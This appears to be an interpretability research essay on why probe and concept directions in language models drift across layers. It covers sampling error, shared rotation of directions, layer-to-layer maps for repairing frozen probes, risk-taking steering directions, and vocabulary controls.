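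A noisy direction can still classify almost perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't rule this problem out. In Gemma-2-2B, Henry reports that probes fitted to half the passages had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other half, but the difference-in-means directions from two halves had a cosine of only 0.760. In this model, the differences within the pairs are spread over many more dimensions than in most models, which makes their average harder to estimate. Henry fits the agreement between two estimates from n pairs each as

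1 / (1 + c/n)

which has the same form as Varshney's formula for sampling error. The constant c is about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma-2-2B would need roughly 15 times as many pairs for equally stable directions. Someone who trained probes on different passages at each layer of this model could easily mistake sampling error for drift.

The choice of held-out concepts also affects how hard the test is. If "abelian group" is held out of Gangloff's map but "group" isn't, the map has already been fitted to a closely related concept. Holding out a whole field of mathematics, such as topology, would be a harder test of whether the drift is shared.

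### Why directions would turn together

Some shared drift follows from the way a transformer layer works. Each layer adds F(h) to the residual stream h. If we approximate F(h) by a matrix A times h, plus a constant, then a difference Δ between two class averages becomes

Δ + AΔ = (I + A)Δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The constant cancels because it is the same for both classes. The matrix A belongs to the layer, so the same rule applies to sentiment, truth and any other property. Over several layers, the matrices multiply into a single matrix M, and the later class difference is

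Δ′ = MΔ + r

where r is whatever the shared rule misses, such as information about this concept that attention brings in from other tokens. Shared drift comes from M, while concept-specific change comes from r.

If A were symmetric, the layer would stretch the space along fixed axes without rotating it as a whole. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured how far A is from symmetric in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. The antisymmetric part of A, which produces the rotation, had a magnitude 0.675 to 0.687 times that of the whole matrix, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. The rotation is therefore about what we would expect from an arbitrary layer, so explaining it doesn't require a special purpose.

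In these models, concept directions turned by about 29° per layer, a cosine of 0.875, which is close to what Gangloff found in much larger models. Oskin then fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token activations, without using the concepts, and applied it to the concept directions. The rotation accounted for 93% of their variation at the next layer, compared with 76% when assuming no change. A rotation fitted to one set of texts kept 98% to 99% of this agreement on other texts.

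The remaining error corresponds to an angle of about 15° per layer. If these errors accumulated independently over ten layers, the corrected directions would have a cosine of about 0.70 with the true ones, compared with 0.26 for uncorrected directions. Shared rotation would then explain most of the narrowness of a band in these models, but a corrected probe would still lose noticeable accuracy when moved across many layers.

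Concept directions can rotate together even though most of the residual stream doesn't. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the full activations, and about 64% of the resulting state was new content. When a late probe is moved to an earlier layer, a map can't undo this change because no rotation can supply content that the earlier layer lacks.

Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the network. Twenty-five runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. However, a probe's accuracy would usually fall to chance if it were moved across a large random rotation. A narrow band can therefore come from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect what the model can do.

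### Directions for risk-taking

The risk-taking directions in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* also seem to turn together. The paper builds them in nine ways, from sources such as instructions to take risks, the model's own choices in gambling tasks, and descriptions of thrill-seeking people.

When two directions turn together across layers, researchers should compare them within each layer. Computing the cosine at each layer and then averaging the cosines gave values about eight times as high as averaging each direction across layers before computing the cosine. Averaging the directions first mixes vectors from distant layers, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, and so obscures the relationship between the two directions. A probe averaged over a wide range of layers could have the same problem.

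Only one direction, based on risk-taking personas, persisted across depth. This doesn't contradict shared rotation, because a rotation can leave some directions in place, as the Earth's axis stays fixed while the planet turns. The direction may also have persisted because the researchers averaged activations over the model's responses in persona, whereas most of the other methods used only the last token of the prompt. Averaging over many tokens may pick out a steady feature of the writing style.

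If the rotation is shared, a map fitted to other data should predict that the persona direction stays fixed and the others rotate. The other eight risk-taking directions are far too few to determine a rotation in thousands of dimensions, so fitting the map would require many more concepts or a large set of token activations like Oskin's.

### Fitting a map on other concepts

To find out whether drift is shared, we can learn a map between layers from other concepts and see whether it repairs the probe. For a sentiment probe that works at layer 10 but fails at layer 20, the test has four steps:

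1. Train a new sentiment probe at layer 20 to check that the information is still readable there.
2. Fit a linear map T that turns layer 20 activations into estimates of layer 10 activations, using texts about other concepts in which sentiment doesn't vary.
3. Check that T repairs the probes for several concepts left out of the fit.
4. Apply the frozen sentiment probe to the mapped activations, so that its score is w·T(h(20)) + b.

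The table shows what AUROC to expect if native probes have a d′ of 3 and scatter is equal in every direction. In the first row, the map is off by 30° for sentiment.

| Change between layers 10 and 20 | Frozen probe | Frozen probe with map | Native probe at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction turns by 60° | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Only sentiment turns by 60° | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| The model loses the sentiment information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

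In the second row, the other concepts haven't moved, so the map learns to change nothing and can't help the sentiment probe. Recovery therefore suggests that sentiment drifted along with the other concepts. If the probe doesn't recover, the native probe shows whether the model has lost the information or now represents sentiment differently.

Real results will often fall between the first two rows, so it is useful to report how much of the lost separation the map restores:

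(d′ with map − d′ without map) / (native d′ − d′ without map)

In the first row, the map raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.6, which is 73% of the way to the native value of 3.

Failure is informative only if the map works for other held-out concepts. Otherwise the map may be bad, or it may not cover the part of the space the sentiment probe uses. Gangloff's map, for example, learns only from the directions its training concepts span.

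Recovery shows only that the information the old probe detected is still present in a transformed form. A native probe at the later layer may detect something else. Suppose a truth probe from layer 6 actually detects whether a city and a country belong together. Even with a good map, it would detect that same match at layer 20 and still get negated statements backwards. The test therefore needs examples, such as negated statements, for which the possible meanings of the label predict different answers.

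Gangloff and Oskin both used a version of this test on concept directions, and the map helped in both cases. Neither measured a frozen probe's accuracy before and after mapping. Their results make shared drift the most likely explanation for much of the turning, but they don't show why any particular probe has a narrow band.

### Why the concept's own labels prove less

A map fitted directly on sentiment can always align the sentiment directions from layers 10 and 20, because any direction can be rotated onto any other. Fitting the map this way would be easier, but it would succeed even if the two layers encoded sentiment in unrelated ways.

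Fitting the map to labelled examples has the same problem. The mapped probe's score, w·T(h(20)) + b, is the same score that a probe with weights Tᵀw would give directly at layer 20 (Tᵀ is the transpose of T). If T can be any matrix, Tᵀw can be any vector. Choosing T to fit the sentiment labels then amounts to training a new probe, and its success shows only that sentiment is readable at layer 20, which the first step of the test has already established.

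Leaving out the labels doesn't fully solve this. Ordinary text contains positive and negative opinions, so a flexible map fitted to it could learn how the model's representation of sentiment changes, even without labels. This is a possible weakness of Oskin's test, although restricting the map to a rotation leaves it less room to treat one concept differently from the others. Fitting the map on texts with constant sentiment avoids the problem, and comparing that map with one fitted on ordinary text would show how large the effect is.

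### What a wide band leaves open

For a wide band, checking whether the wording alone predicts the labels is a more useful control than the map test, which adds little when the frozen probe already works. In Gangloff's models, concept vectors separated texts about their concept from other texts with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79, and did so about equally well from roughly a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer. A method based only on word statistics scored 0.98. Among texts that this method scored about equally, the vectors reached only 0.59 to 0.64.

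Much of the steady performance could therefore come from vocabulary. Gangloff built new vectors at every layer, so this plateau isn't a transfer band, but a frozen probe that detects vocabulary could have a wide band for the same reason. Such a band needn't begin at the first layer, because attention has to carry information about the vocabulary to the last token. Before any layer had run, the last token's embedding separated concepts no better than chance, while the average embedding over all tokens in a text scored 0.90 to 0.91.

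A wide band can also come from information that the model carries without using, as seems to happen with preferences in the last layers of Gemma-3-27B. Whether a direction counts as used depends on which output is measured. The persistent risk-taking direction belongs to a group based on personality descriptions. Adding directions from this group changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but didn't reliably increase risk-taking in any of 40 behavioural tests. Gangloff's vectors had a similarly limited effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, adding a concept's vector during text generation moved the model's representation of the resulting text towards the concept for 36 of 53 concepts, but the concept's name almost never appeared.

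To show that a wide band reflects a stable code the model uses, researchers would need to control for wording and then intervene with one fixed direction at several layers across the band. If the direction works as a probe throughout the band but affects the output only when added in the band's first few layers, the model probably uses the information early and just carries it forward after that.
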